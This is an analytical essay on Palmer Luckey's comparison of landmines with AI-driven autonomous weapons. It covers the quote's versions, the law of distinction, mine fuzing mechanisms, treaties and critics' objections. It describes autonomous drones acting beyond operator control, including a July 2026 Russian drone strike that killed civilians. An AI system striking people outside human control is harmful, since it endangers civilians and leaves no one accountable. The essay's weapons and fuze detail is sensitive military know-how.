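# Palmer Luckey's landmine argument for autonomous weapons

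## What Palmer Luckey said, where and when

Palmer Luckey is an American inventor and co-founder of Anduril Industries, a California company that makes weapons and surveillance equipment run by artificial intelligence. He often defends such weapons by comparing them with landmines. A landmine will blow up a school bus as readily as a tank, and Luckey asks what is moral about preferring a weapon like that to one that can tell the two apart. He has worded the argument in several ways since at least October 2024, and the popular version of the quotation mixes those wordings.

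Luckey started the virtual reality company Oculus at 19 and sold it to Facebook for $2 billion in 2014. Facebook later fired him. Luckey says this was because he gave $9,000 to a group that supported Donald Trump, but Mark Zuckerberg has denied that politics was the reason, according to CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*. In 2017 Luckey and four partners founded Anduril, named after a sword in *The Lord of the Rings*. Its products include the Altius, a drone that launches from a tube, unfolds its wings and can carry a 30-pound warhead; the Roadrunner, a jet-powered interceptor that attacks other drones and can land again if it finds none; a submarine the size of a school bus; and the Fury, a fighter jet without a cockpit. Its Lattice software collects data from satellites, radar, drones and cameras and coordinates the machines. When Luckey spoke to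 the Hoover Institution (2026), a research institute at Stanford University, Anduril had about 7,000 employees and a valuation of around $60 billion. Brian Schimpf is its chief executive, though journalists sometimes give Luckey that title.

### Autonomous weapons, landmines and the rule of distinction

An autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without further human action once someone has activated it. With remote control, a pilot steers the weapon over a radio link. According to Michigan Public's *He created Oculus headsets as a teenager* (2024), the crew programs an Anduril drone before take-off to look for, say, Russian tanks, and after launch it searches for, identifies and attacks them with no one guiding it. An autonomous weapon may still be under human supervision if a person can stop it in time. Luckey says all Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" for this purpose.

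Luckey says only "landmine", but his example of a bus and a tank makes sense only for anti-vehicle mines, which either vehicle is heavy enough to set off. The law treats these differently from anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off, usually by stepping on them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines for the states that have joined it. International law restricts where and how armies may use anti-vehicle mines but does not generally ban them, so most armies may still lawfully lay the weapon Luckey presents as the bad alternative.

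Luckey's example appeals to the rule of distinction in the law of war, which requires attackers to tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects. It contrasts a tank, an obvious military target, with a bus full of children, which is plainly civilian. Luckey does not name the rule in any of the versions below, but he claims that a weapon with sensors and software can help an army obey it in a way that an ordinary mine cannot.

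Luckey also regards existing mines as autonomous. In the question session after his TED talk, he placed anti-ship mines in a long line of tools, going back to pit traps and spike traps, whose makers and users are absent when the violence happens. On that view, the landmine comparison is between two autonomous weapons that differ only in whether they can sense what they are about to hit.

### The versions in order

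The earliest known version comes from Luckey's conversation with Jim Gash, the president of Pepperdine University in California, at the university on Tuesday, 1 October 2024. The date follows from Business Insider's report, *Anduril's Palmer Luckey slammed restrictions on AI use in the military* (2024), which ran the next day. Luckey told Gash that many of America's adversaries were running a "shadow campaign" in the United Nations to trick Western countries into keeping AI out of their weapons. States discuss rules for autonomous weapons there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that also covers mines. Whether such a campaign exists is a separate factual question. Luckey asked what "moral victory" there was in having to use bigger bombs, with more collateral damage, because the rules forbade weapons that could get past Russian or Chinese jamming and strike precisely.

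Gizmodo's *'I'm a Propagandist'* quotes the landmine argument alongside these remarks. Responding to critics who say that a robot should never decide who lives and who dies, Luckey asked "where's the moral high ground in a landmine" that cannot tell "a school bus full of kids" from "a Russian tank". Anyone who holds that no machine may ever decide over life and death has to explain what they think of a mine, which kills whoever sets it off without any person choosing the victim at that moment. In this form, the argument tests the critics' consistency but does not yet show that the smarter weapon is better.

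Six months later, on 8 April 2025, Luckey gave a TED talk, *The AI Arsenal That Could Stop World War III*, about how autonomous weapons could deter China from invading Taiwan. He brought up landmines after the talk, when the technologist Bilawal Sidhu observed that some people think nobody should build autonomous systems or "killer robots" at all, and asked for his view. Luckey answered, "I love killer robots." He said that ruling out a technology that might give better results was an abdication of responsibility, and that "There's no moral high ground in saying, I refuse to use AI" when the reason is not wanting mines to distinguish between "a school bus full of children and Russian armor" (Luckey, 2025).

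The TED version is harsher than the Pepperdine one. At Pepperdine Luckey asked a question about the mine, but at TED he passed judgment on anyone who declines to improve it. He also gave that person a motive hardly anyone would admit to, which is wanting mines to stay unable to tell targets apart. The critics he had just paraphrased believe that a robot should never pull the trigger, and someone can believe that and still wish that mines did not kill schoolchildren. The TED version is the weakest of the set as a description of his opponents' views, although he immediately softened it by adding that people should judge such uses "problem by problem" and ask each time whether someone is taking responsibility for the force.

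The best-known version is from the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. The correspondent Sharyn Alfonsi told him that autonomous weapons frighten some people. He agreed that the idea was scary, but said that a weapon without any intelligence was "a lot scarier". CBS News' *Anduril CEO unveils the Fury unmanned fighter jet* quotes him as saying that there was "no moral high ground to making a land mine" that could not tell a bus full of children from "Russian armor". It also reports him saying that the choice was "between smart weapons and dumb weapons", and that having no weapons was not an option. By "dumb" he means that a weapon cannot sense what it is about to hit.

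CBS published this on 18 May 2025, but Alfonsi had interviewed him in April, the same month as the TED conference, so it is unclear which wording he used first. Either way, he had replaced the tank with "Russian armor" by the time of his TED talk. CBS prints an ellipsis between the sentence about the mine and the one about smart and dumb weapons, so he may have said something in between.

The added sentence matters more than the change of vehicle. At Pepperdine and at TED, Luckey left his listeners to infer the alternative to an AI weapon. On *60 Minutes* he said that armies will have weapons regardless, and that a smart weapon replaces one without intelligence. If that is right, the comparison with a mine is fair, but it is the wrong comparison if an army that gave up the autonomous weapon would instead use a piloted drone or hold its fire. The *60 Minutes* version is the most useful one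 to test because it states the argument's main premise.

On 7 December 2025 Luckey appeared on *Fox News Sunday* with Shannon Bream. Fox News lists the interview under that date without giving his words, but Thubron quotes several sentences from it in *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives*. Luckey told Bream that decisions about killing are too morally fraught for anyone to leave out the best technology available, whether "it's AI or quantum, or anything else." He said there was "no moral high ground in using inferior technology", even if doing so allowed a country to boast that it never lets a robot decide who lives and who dies. In the sentences Thubron quotes, Luckey doesn't mention landmines or any other weapon. He states the general principle behind the landmine comparison, but assumes, without giving an example, that AI is the better technology.

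Luckey did not use the line in two long interviews from 2026, though he had a chance to in both. On 7 April, in SpyCast's *Palmer Luckey on the Next Generation of Intelligence* (2026), Sasha Ingber asked him about the AI company Anthropic, which wanted to limit how the Pentagon used its model. He appealed to civilian control of the military, arguing that elected leaders should set such limits rather than a company's chief executive. At the Hoover event on 7 May, Peter Robinson read him a warning by Henry Kissinger about AI fighter planes meeting in combat. Luckey replied that the AI in a fighter jet is quite unlike a chatbot, and used a different pair of objects as his example, a fishing boat and a Chinese destroyer. He said a destroyer's heat, outline, radio emissions and wake are so distinctive that he would bet his life on the machine never confusing the two.

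Luckey uses the bus and the tank to illustrate how badly a dumb weapon like a landmine tells targets apart, which nobody disputes. He uses a similar example, the boat and the destroyer, to assert how well a smart weapon does it, which is an empirical matter and much more open to challenge.

Luckey's earliest known use of the landmine argument was at Pepperdine in October 2024, but he speaks in public so often that he may well have used it earlier. He was certainly making the general argument by then. Gizmodo's *Palmer Luckey Says It's a 'Certainty' That Future AI Will Kill* reports a Bloomberg interview from earlier in 2024 in which he told Emily Chang that existing technologies are often "much worse" than AI, though the passages it quotes don't mention mines. The Logan Bartlett Show's *How Palmer Luckey Got Fired For Making a $9,000 Donation* advertised his view that autonomous defence systems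 lead to "more ethical wars". It appeared when Anduril was worth $8.5 billion, so before August 2024, when investors raised the figure to $14 billion.

### How the quotation drifted

In the popular version of the line, Luckey declares that there is "no moral high ground" in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. This combines a question he asked at Pepperdine, where he said "tank", with the declaration he made at TED and on *60 Minutes*, where he said "Russian armor". The merged version is a fair paraphrase and is unlikely to mislead anyone about his general opinion, but it omits his sentence about smart and dumb weapons and the opponents he was answering, who differed between occasions. Some retellings also date the *60 Minutes* appearance to 2024 instead of 2025.

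Luckey often uses the phrase "moral high ground." At TED he used it twice within minutes, the second time about remote control, when he said there was no moral high ground in telling an enemy that all it has to do to win is jam the signal. The technology site TechRadar has run two of his quotes containing the phrase as quotes of the day. *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) featured the sentence about inferior technology in June 2026, and the landmine quote followed in August.

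That August article, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky*, gives the wrong source for its quotation. It prints the passage that begins "It's a scary idea" and ends with the school bus and Russian armor, and says that Luckey spoke it in the question session of a TED talk. The passage is not in the TED transcript. CBS has it word for word, as Luckey's reply to Alfonsi. In his TED answer to Sidhu, Luckey opens with his love of killer robots, never calls the idea scary, and criticises people who refuse to use AI, whereas in the passage TechRadar printed he criticises "making a land mine". The mistake is easy to miss because the TED session includes a sentence that sounds almost the same.

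### "I'm a propagandist"

At Pepperdine, Luckey also made a remark that his critics could reasonably use against him. He had studied journalism in college, and he told Gash that someone had recently asked whether he still thought like a journalist. "Absolutely not, I'm a propagandist," he said. "I'll twist the truth." He explained that he would present only his own version if he thought it would get people to believe what he needed them to believe.

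He may have been partly showing off. In the same conversation he said that societies need people who are "sick in that way", meaning people who lose no sleep over making tools of violence, and he plainly enjoys shocking an audience. But he has said something similar in a more sober tone. At the Hoover event he reminded his listeners that he makes billions of dollars from selling arms and told them, "Don't trust me." He said they should ask the people in the military who have to use the weapons, and he named the Air Force unit that flies Anduril's Fury. Those people know far more about the aircraft than an outsider does, but they are also his customers.

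The remark is a good reason to discount claims that rest on Luckey's word alone, such as the alleged campaign at the United Nations and the destroyer that no machine could mistake. It is not a reason to reject the landmine comparison, because a pressure-triggered mine cannot tell a bus from a tank, whoever points it out. His choice of comparison deserves the closest scrutiny, since a self-described propagandist can present only his own version without saying anything false, by picking the alternative that makes his product look best. A mine that would blow up a school bus is a very convenient alternative for a company that sells weapons able to sense what they are targeting.

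## The case that smarter weapons spare civilians

A convenient comparison can still belong to a good argument. Luckey gives his in fragments and leaves some of the steps for his listeners to supply. In order, they are:

1. Armies already use weapons that strike without any person deciding at that moment. (Luckey states this.)
2. Some of those weapons, such as landmines, strike blindly. (Luckey states this.)
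3. Sensors and AI would let them recognise civilians and spare them. (Luckey states this.)
4. An army that gives up the smarter weapon will use a dumber one instead. (Luckey states this in general terms on *60 Minutes*, and at Pepperdine he said it of bigger bombs.)
5. The army will not use the smarter weapon so much more often that it harms more civilians in total. (Luckey needs this but leaves it unsaid.)
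6. Refusing the smarter weapon therefore costs civilian lives. (Luckey implies this when he calls refusal an abdication of responsibility.)
7. No other objection to letting machines kill outweighs those lives. (Luckey needs this but leaves it unsaid.)
8. So a ban on the whole category is wrong. (Luckey states this.)

The assumption about total harm matters because Luckey wants very large numbers of these weapons. He told the TED audience that Anduril's software makes it possible to deploy millions of them. If a smart weapon makes half as many mistakes per strike, but an army carries out ten times as many strikes, the army makes five times as many mistakes. Luckey would probably reply that large arsenals prevent wars, since he thinks countries fight only when they disagree about who would win. He may be right, but the landmine comparison doesn't support that claim.

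### Weapons that already act on their own

When journalists tell Luckey not to open Pandora's box, he answers that it has been open for decades. His examples of existing autonomous weapons include more than traps and sea mines. At TED he cited anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the radars of air-defence batteries; Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, which can lock on to targets and fire without an operator; and the close-in guns that protect ships from missiles and drones.

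Luckey is right that autonomous weapons already exist, and people with no stake in Anduril agree. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin lists the Patriot air-defence missile, anti-tank mines, loitering munitions and the Phalanx ship's gun as examples. The US Navy describes Phalanx as able to search for, evaluate, track and engage targets autonomously.

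Most of these weapons, however, have targets that are easy to recognise. An anti-radiation missile homes in on radar signals, which school buses do not emit. A ship's gun fires at small, fast objects flying towards the ship. These systems show that armed forces already let machines choose among military objects in places with few civilians. Picking out an armoured vehicle on a road that buses also use is harder.

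### Jamming, scale and bigger bombs

Luckey objects to the alternative of having a human pilot control every weapon by radio, because an enemy only has to jam the link and then "everything falls apart." He adds that a large war would involve too many machines for each to have its own operator. He told CBS News that he would like one person to command 100 aircraft.

Taken alone, these are reasons why autonomy helps an army win. They matter for civilians only if Luckey was right when he said at Pepperdine that an army without jam-resistant precision weapons will use bigger bombs instead. The physics of blast supports that claim. Under the usual scaling rule, the explosive needed to put a given pressure on a target grows with the cube of the miss distance, so halving the miss cuts the charge needed to about an eighth.

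The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the CCW, gives examples of precision weapons. American aircraft flew hundreds of sorties over seven years against the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The newer Small Diameter Bomb II weighs about 200 pounds and uses radar and infrared sensors to find and classify targets. Its small warhead lowers the risk to anyone nearby. The DAGR missile carries a 10-pound warhead and is designed to land within a metre of its target.

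The bridge strike is good evidence for precision but not for autonomy, because the aircrew chose the bridge and pointed the laser at it. The Small Diameter Bomb is closer to what Luckey has in mind, since its own sensors search for the target. But the paper describes what the bomb's designers intended while it was still under development, and gives no figures on civilians harmed.

### How an anti-vehicle mine fires

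An ordinary anti-vehicle mine detects almost nothing about what it destroys. The most common kind has a pressure plate that generally takes more than 100 kg to set off, according to the Swiss demining foundation FSD. That threshold excludes most people on foot but not cars, tractors or buses.

A tilt-rod mine has a pole about a metre high on top. As Wikipedia's *Tilt-rod fuze* explains, a vehicle driving over the mine pushes the pole aside and releases a spring-loaded striker. A delay of about half a second lets the vehicle roll forward so that the blast hits its belly. A magnetic-influence fuze needs no contact because it responds to the change in the magnetic field when a large mass of steel passes. Each of the three kinds reacts to a single physical effect that both a school bus and a tank produce.

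Acoustic and seismic sensors give a mine more information by picking up engine noise and ground vibration, which differ between tracked and wheeled vehicles. Senft (2022), in *Russian PTKM-1R Top-attack Anti-vehicle Mine Documented in Ukraine (2022)*, describes a Russian mine that can detect a vehicle at 100 metres and compares both signals with a stored database. Once the vehicle comes within 50 metres, the mine tilts towards it and launches a small munition about 30 metres into the air. The munition scans the ground with infrared and radar, then fires down through the vehicle's roof. A camera with recognition software could add shape, colour and markings, the features a person uses to recognise a school bus.

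The American equivalent is the XM204, which Textron Systems makes for the US Army. Two soldiers can carry the 38-kg launcher, which holds four munitions and has seismic and acoustic sensors and a radar on a telescopic mast. Wasserbly (2024), in *AUSA 2024*, reports that the sensors are meant to help distinguish vehicles from people. Once armed, the launcher fires its munitions autonomously, and each munition uses its own sensors to find the vehicle. Soldiers can set the XM204 to destroy itself after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Army first fielded it in Europe on 4 December 2025, with a cavalry regiment in Germany, according to Chambers (2026), in *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release*.

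The XM204 is an improvement for someone walking past, and its timer should spare people who return to the area weeks later. It is less clear that it would help the children on Luckey's bus. Textron Systems' sales brochure, *XM204 Top Attack Munition*, describes the mine as "optimized for heavy wheeled and tracked vehicles." A full-size school bus is a heavy wheeled vehicle, and the brochure does not claim that the mine can tell military vehicles from civilian ones. The timer, which probably accounts for much of the humanitarian benefit, requires no AI.

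Luckey's choice between smart and dumb weapons also omits weapons that combine sensors with human supervision. The M93 Hornet, an earlier American mine, had seismic, acoustic and infrared sensors, but a human operator had to confirm the shot by remote control. The Army ended the programme in 1997 after 441 units, which Senft attributes to the collapse of the Soviet tank threat and a price of $119,190 per mine. Cost and lack of need, rather than a moral objection to AI, kept that army's mines dumb, and lifting every restriction on autonomous weapons would not change either of those.

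### Earlier and parallel versions

Years before Luckey made his argument, Arkin made a more ambitious one in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He proposed that robots could eventually obey the law of war better than human soldiers do, mainly because a robot does not have to protect itself. A frightened soldier who is unsure whether someone is armed may shoot first, whereas a commander can let a robot wait and risk being destroyed. Robots could also carry better sensors, combine information from more sources, and act without anger or fear. If they worked alongside soldiers, they could record and report violations.

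Arkin adds that robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into what they already believe. He cites the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

He relies on a US Army Surgeon General's survey of troops in Iraq for evidence of how human troops treat noncombatants. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. Seventeen percent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Forty-five percent of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

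These figures show plenty of room for improvement, but they don't show that robots would do better. Arkin acknowledges that his laboratory had tested only a prototype, in simulation, and he counts telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. He expects success "not soon and not easily", and first in narrow situations in wars between states. If robots came to outperform soldiers, he thinks there might be a moral imperative to use them, much as Human Rights Watch had urged armies to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He calls an outright ban premature, but he supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

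Arkin's comparison with human soldiers is fairer to the critics than Luckey's comparison with landmines. Many of them fear that a machine will replace a person's judgment, so the relevant comparison is with the person, who is much harder to outperform than a pressure plate.

Others have appealed to the safety of soldiers. An opinion piece excerpted in HotAir's *Robot weapons* (2015) cites the philosopher B. J. Strawser, who holds that leaders must protect soldiers in a justified fight as much as they can without hindering them from acting justly. The writer infers a moral obligation to use an AI weapon wherever it can do a dangerous job in a person's place. Luckey made a similar appeal at TED, calling it "a betrayal" to give troops anything less than the available technology. This is an argument for replacing soldiers with machines in the field, but doing so doesn't by itself make civilians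 any safer.

The argument reached the UN well before Luckey used it. In the CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told delegates that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology can do today, since the technology may improve. Two years later the United States went further in its working paper and named five ways in which autonomy could protect civilians:

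- munitions that destroy or disarm themselves
- software that helps commanders notice civilians, for instance by searching hours of drone video
- better estimates of what a strike will damage
- automatic identification and engagement of targets
- fewer snap decisions to shoot in self-defence, because robots scout ahead or automatic guns stop incoming rockets

It concluded that states should encourage such innovation "rather than trying to stigmatize or ban" it. Yet most of the list does not require a weapon that selects and strikes targets by itself. Only automatic engagement and the guns that shoot down rockets do. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore leave the timers, the video analysis and the damage estimates untouched.

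Trae Stephens, who co-founded Anduril with Luckey and others, made a similar case in a July 2026 *Washington Post* essay written with the investor Katherine Boyle.

### A treaty that already makes an exception for sensors

One existing ban does treat sensing as a reason for leniency. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) prohibits its members from using weapons that scatter explosive submunitions of under 20 kg each. Its drafters exempted any munition that meets all of five conditions, in order to avoid indiscriminate effects over an area and the danger from duds:

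- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs out

A weapon must meet all five criteria, as the Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* points out. Jenzen-Jones (2021) checked several weapons against them in *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, which passes, releases two submunitions of 6 to 7 kg that descend by parachute and use infrared sensors and radar to search for vehicles.

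The American CBU-105 bomb does not qualify for the convention's exemption, because it releases too many submunitions (40) and each is too light (3.4 kg). The United States nevertheless cited the exemption in its 2018 paper and gave the CBU-105 as its example. The bomb does have the sensors, and the United States is not a member of the convention, so the CBU-105 still works as an example of sensing, though not of a weapon the convention would allow.

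The exemption gives Luckey a useful but modest precedent, since governments that were banning a whole class of weapon accepted that sensors can make some weapons in that class less dangerous. A "single target object" may be a bus or a tank, and Jenzen-Jones notes that older submunitions still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Newer designs do better. The BONUS shell, for example, senses an object's heat, measures its height and width with a laser, and rejects anything outside the stored profile. The convention also doesn't apply to mines, so it doesn't directly bear on the weapon in Luckey's example.

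The precedent also suggests that a treaty on autonomous weapons need not ban all of them. The drafters prohibited most cluster munitions but allowed those with better safeguards.

### What Luckey concedes

In a 2024 Bloomberg interview reported by Gizmodo, Luckey called it "a certainty" that AI will kill people it should not if it becomes central to how countries fight. He said people must remain accountable for those deaths, because nothing else will drive improvement. His argument allows for such mistakes, since it requires only that the smarter weapon kill fewer innocent people than the alternative. But he still has to explain who answers for a mistake, whether the commander, the programmer or the company. Arkin also insists that a human must bear responsibility, and he lists making that responsibility clear among the problems still to solve.

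The kill switch Luckey mentioned on *60 Minutes* fits badly with his case against remote control. An operator needs a working link to use the switch, so an enemy who jams the link also disables the switch. Designers could make a weapon abort whenever it loses contact, but then jamming would defeat the weapon, which is the weakness Luckey wants to remove. In the same interview he described sending Anduril's submarine on a months-long mission without communicating with it. The tasks he listed were listening, hiding and following, but no operator could call off an attack by a submarine that was out of contact. Scale also limits an operator's control, because one person commanding 100 aircraft cannot examine 100 targets at once.

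Luckey's most significant concession is the "problem by problem" test he proposed at TED. Under that test, a ship's gun that shoots down missiles would be judged separately from a drone that hunts people in a city, and the drone might well fail. Luckey uses the test to argue against banning all autonomous weapons, but it gives him no reason to oppose bans on particular ones.

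## Why critics reject the landmine comparison

Most objections to Luckey's argument come from people who were not responding to him, and the oldest predates Anduril by twenty years. Few critics have responded directly to his landmine remark. The theologian Charles Camosy quotes it and replies, but attributes it only to "a co-founder" of the company. Others name Luckey but criticize his motives or his faith in deterrence.

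### General objection: the mine is the wrong benchmark

Jody Williams shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which she coordinated. In her Nobel lecture she said that once the soldier walks away, "the landmine cannot tell the difference between a soldier or a civilian". Luckey starts from the same fact but concludes that armies should have mines that can distinguish soldiers from civilians, whereas Williams concluded that armies should give mines up. The week before she spoke, 122 governments had signed a treaty to do so. She later helped to launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty against autonomous weapons. She opposes both weapons, so Luckey's question at Pepperdine does not expose an inconsistency in her position.

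She thinks outperforming a mine proves very little, because a weapon can be far better than a mine at telling civilians from combatants and still make too many mistakes to use near civilians.

In 2016, years before Luckey's remarks, Monash University philosopher Robert Sparrow told Ethics & International Affairs that people call a technology radically new when they want attention or funding, and say it is nothing new when they want everyone to relax. Those who want everyone to relax about autonomous weapons, he said, might point to a modern anti-tank mine. Luckey makes both kinds of claim, though he could fairly answer that the category is old and the quality of the sensors is new.

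The law gives Luckey a better answer. The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't cover mines designed for vehicles, even those with a device that fires when someone tries to move them. These mines fall under the CCW's mines protocol, which countries tightened in 1996. The protocol doesn't require a mine to tell a bus from a tank. It does forbid armies to direct mines at civilians or lay them indiscriminately, and it requires them to take feasible precautions, record where the mines are and clear them after the fighting. Anti-vehicle mines scattered from a distance need a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible".

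Armies still use such mines. In March 2026, photographs showed American BLU-91/B anti-tank mines outside the Iranian city of Shiraz, about three miles from a missile site, according to four munitions experts cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The United States is the only party to the Iran war known to have the system that drops them. Iranian state media said the devices had killed several people and some had exploded after being handled. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment.

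The mines at Shiraz show that the bad alternative Luckey describes is real, but they also count against his argument. No treaty bans autonomous weapons, so if American aircraft dropped those mines, they did so even though smarter weapons were legal. A sensor that recognises buses also wouldn't protect a person who picks up a mine slightly larger than a tuna can.

The main casualty figures do not show how often a mine destroys a civilian vehicle. *Landmine Monitor 2026*, which campaigners published on 24 November, counts 6,929 casualties from mines and unexploded ordnance together in 2025. About 84% were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The total rose 10% from 2024, and half of the victims were children, according to *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) by the demining charity MAG. Myanmar, which is in a civil war, had 1,891 casualties.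 Syria had 1,602, an increase of more than half, largely because people were going home after the fall of the Assad government. Returning Syrians are in danger because the explosives are still there, and a timer addresses that more cheaply than a camera does.

Luckey can also point out that the ban Williams won has started to lose members. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five cited the threat from Russia, and Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make new mines. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not allow suspension. Even so, 162 states remain bound, including Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga, which joined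 recently.

The withdrawals are good evidence that frightened governments turn to crude weapons, but they do little to show that a ban on autonomous weapons would cause this. None of these six countries was under such a ban, and they wanted mines as well as drones.

The United States never joined the treaty. President Biden's 2022 policy confined American anti-personnel mines to the Korean Peninsula, but on 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo that lifted the geographic limits and allowed regional commanders to use the mines. The memo also ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. In the meantime, anti-personnel mines that US forces scatter from a distance must be able to destroy and deactivate themselves, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

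The Pentagon made its own case for smarter mines when it loosened the rules in 2020, putting the chance of an American mine staying active past its set time at 6 in a million. According to the Daily Herald, ordnance experts have long warned that such mines fail at high rates. Even if the Pentagon is right about the failure rate, the memo that requires the safety features also allows the mines in more places, so safer mines could still do more harm in total.

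### General objection: "smart or dumb" is a false choice

An army can give up autonomous weapons without resorting to weapons that cannot distinguish between targets. It can use a precise weapon and have a person approve each strike, or it can lay no mines at all.

Ray Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, concludes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that AI should inform a decision to fire but a human should make it. He describes an incident in August 2009, when his men were twenty hours into a firefight in the Khowst mountains. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

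Because the error in this story was human, Luckey could use it too. He could say that a tired officer with excellent information still shot at his own men, and that a machine might have done better. Ramos partly agrees, since he thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions could have changed the outcome. But software that advises an officer is compatible with human supervision, so this doesn't help Luckey's case for removing the officer.

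Ramos also expects autonomous weapons to struggle on the ground, though he accepts that they may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. In a city, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and may look the same in each case because the difference is intent. Luckey's example of telling a bus from a tank is easy because the two have different shapes.

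Luckey's best answer is that jamming can make continuous human supervision impossible. Sparrow, who wants a ban, acknowledges in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026) that some Ukrainian drones chase a target by themselves for this reason. But in the case Sparrow describes, a person has already designated the individual or the tank, and the drone only finishes the pursuit. That is another option between a mine that can't distinguish between targets and a machine that selects its own, although it works only if someone can see the target before the link fails.

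Autonomous machines also do not necessarily replace indiscriminate weapons. In May 2026 the US Army tested a driverless version of its Volcano mine dispenser, which can cover about 32 acres with up to 960 mines. It laid two minefields without human assistance at Camp Grayling in Michigan, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*. Automating how mines are laid does not make them any better at distinguishing between the vehicles that drive over them.

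### General objection: a machine should not decide to kill a person

Many critics would oppose an autonomous weapon from Anduril even if it never confused a bus with a tank. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has said that some decisions "must remain forever human", above all the taking of a life. In August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line" by letting machines target people (Moffett, *Faster, not wiser*, 2026).

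Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in their 2025 report *A Hazard to Human Rights* that a machine cannot understand the value of a life, so when it selects a person to kill, it reduces that person to data and violates their dignity. Sparrow similarly argues that respect requires a soldier who kills, even in war, to relate to the enemy in some way as one person to another, which a machine cannot do.

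Elke Schwarz, a political theorist in London, worries about what such killing does to the side that carries it out. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), she and Neil Renic compare autonomous weapons with earlier systematic violence, including colonial warfare and genocide. The perpetrators of that violence categorized people by certain characteristics, then killed them dispassionately through systems that diffused responsibility. The comparison is about process, so it would apply even if the software sorted people correctly.

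CBS put Guterres's view to Luckey, including that autonomous weapons are "morally repugnant". Luckey said he usually doesn't bother to argue with people who think this, but when he does, he asks whether they want NATO to have squirt guns or slingshots. That reply defends having weapons but doesn't address whether a machine should choose whom they kill.

Luckey could make stronger arguments. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) argues that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and feels compassion, when real soldiers often do none of these things. Luckey could add that artillery crews routinely kill people they never see. It is hard to explain why a conscript suffers a greater indignity when he is killed by a drone that identified him than by a shell that happened to land on him. The parents of the children on the bus may also give little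 weight to an objection that would hold even if the weapon worked perfectly.

Critics disagree about mines, which also gives Luckey's original question some force. Williams rejects them, but Sparrow told Jacobin that some modern anti-tank mines can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle, and that it is "hard to get too worried" about them. Tanks have crews, so if such a mine is tolerable, it cannot always be wrong for a machine to select a target with people inside.

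Sparrow's most likely reply is that weapons differ in how much they leave to the machine. A pressure plate leaves almost nothing to it, because the soldiers who buried the mine decided in advance that it would blow up any heavy vehicle on that road. A weapon that identifies each vehicle leaves much more to the machine. This ability is what Luckey values most and what troubles these critics, so no improvement in accuracy will resolve their disagreement.

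### General objection: no one may be answerable for the machine's errors

In his 2007 paper *Killer Robots*, Sparrow asked whom we should blame if an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime. The programmers may have warned that the system could behave unpredictably. The commander who sent it did not choose the target and could not have foreseen the choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense. Sparrow argued that if war is just only when someone can be held responsible for its deaths, armies should not use a weapon that leaves nobody responsible. Human Rights Watch adds that victims have a right to a remedy, which is hard to obtain when nobody is responsible.

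On 6 July 2026 Russia launched drones at Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. They flew beyond their operators' control and used AI to look for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One went off course and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, Oleksiy Svirin and Roman Karpiy. Moffett calls this the first reported use of such weapons against civilians. Sparrow doubts that the drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen gas cylinders as its target, picked the service station and launched it.

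Those human choices are Luckey's best answer to Sparrow. Moffett thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets was probably a war crime, and particular people must have decided to do it. Responsibility for the flying error is harder to assign. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, proposes that the Pentagon define what human judgment requires throughout an engagement, instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activation. If the law held commanders to such a standard, they would be responsible for sending a weapon somewhere it could not be trusted.

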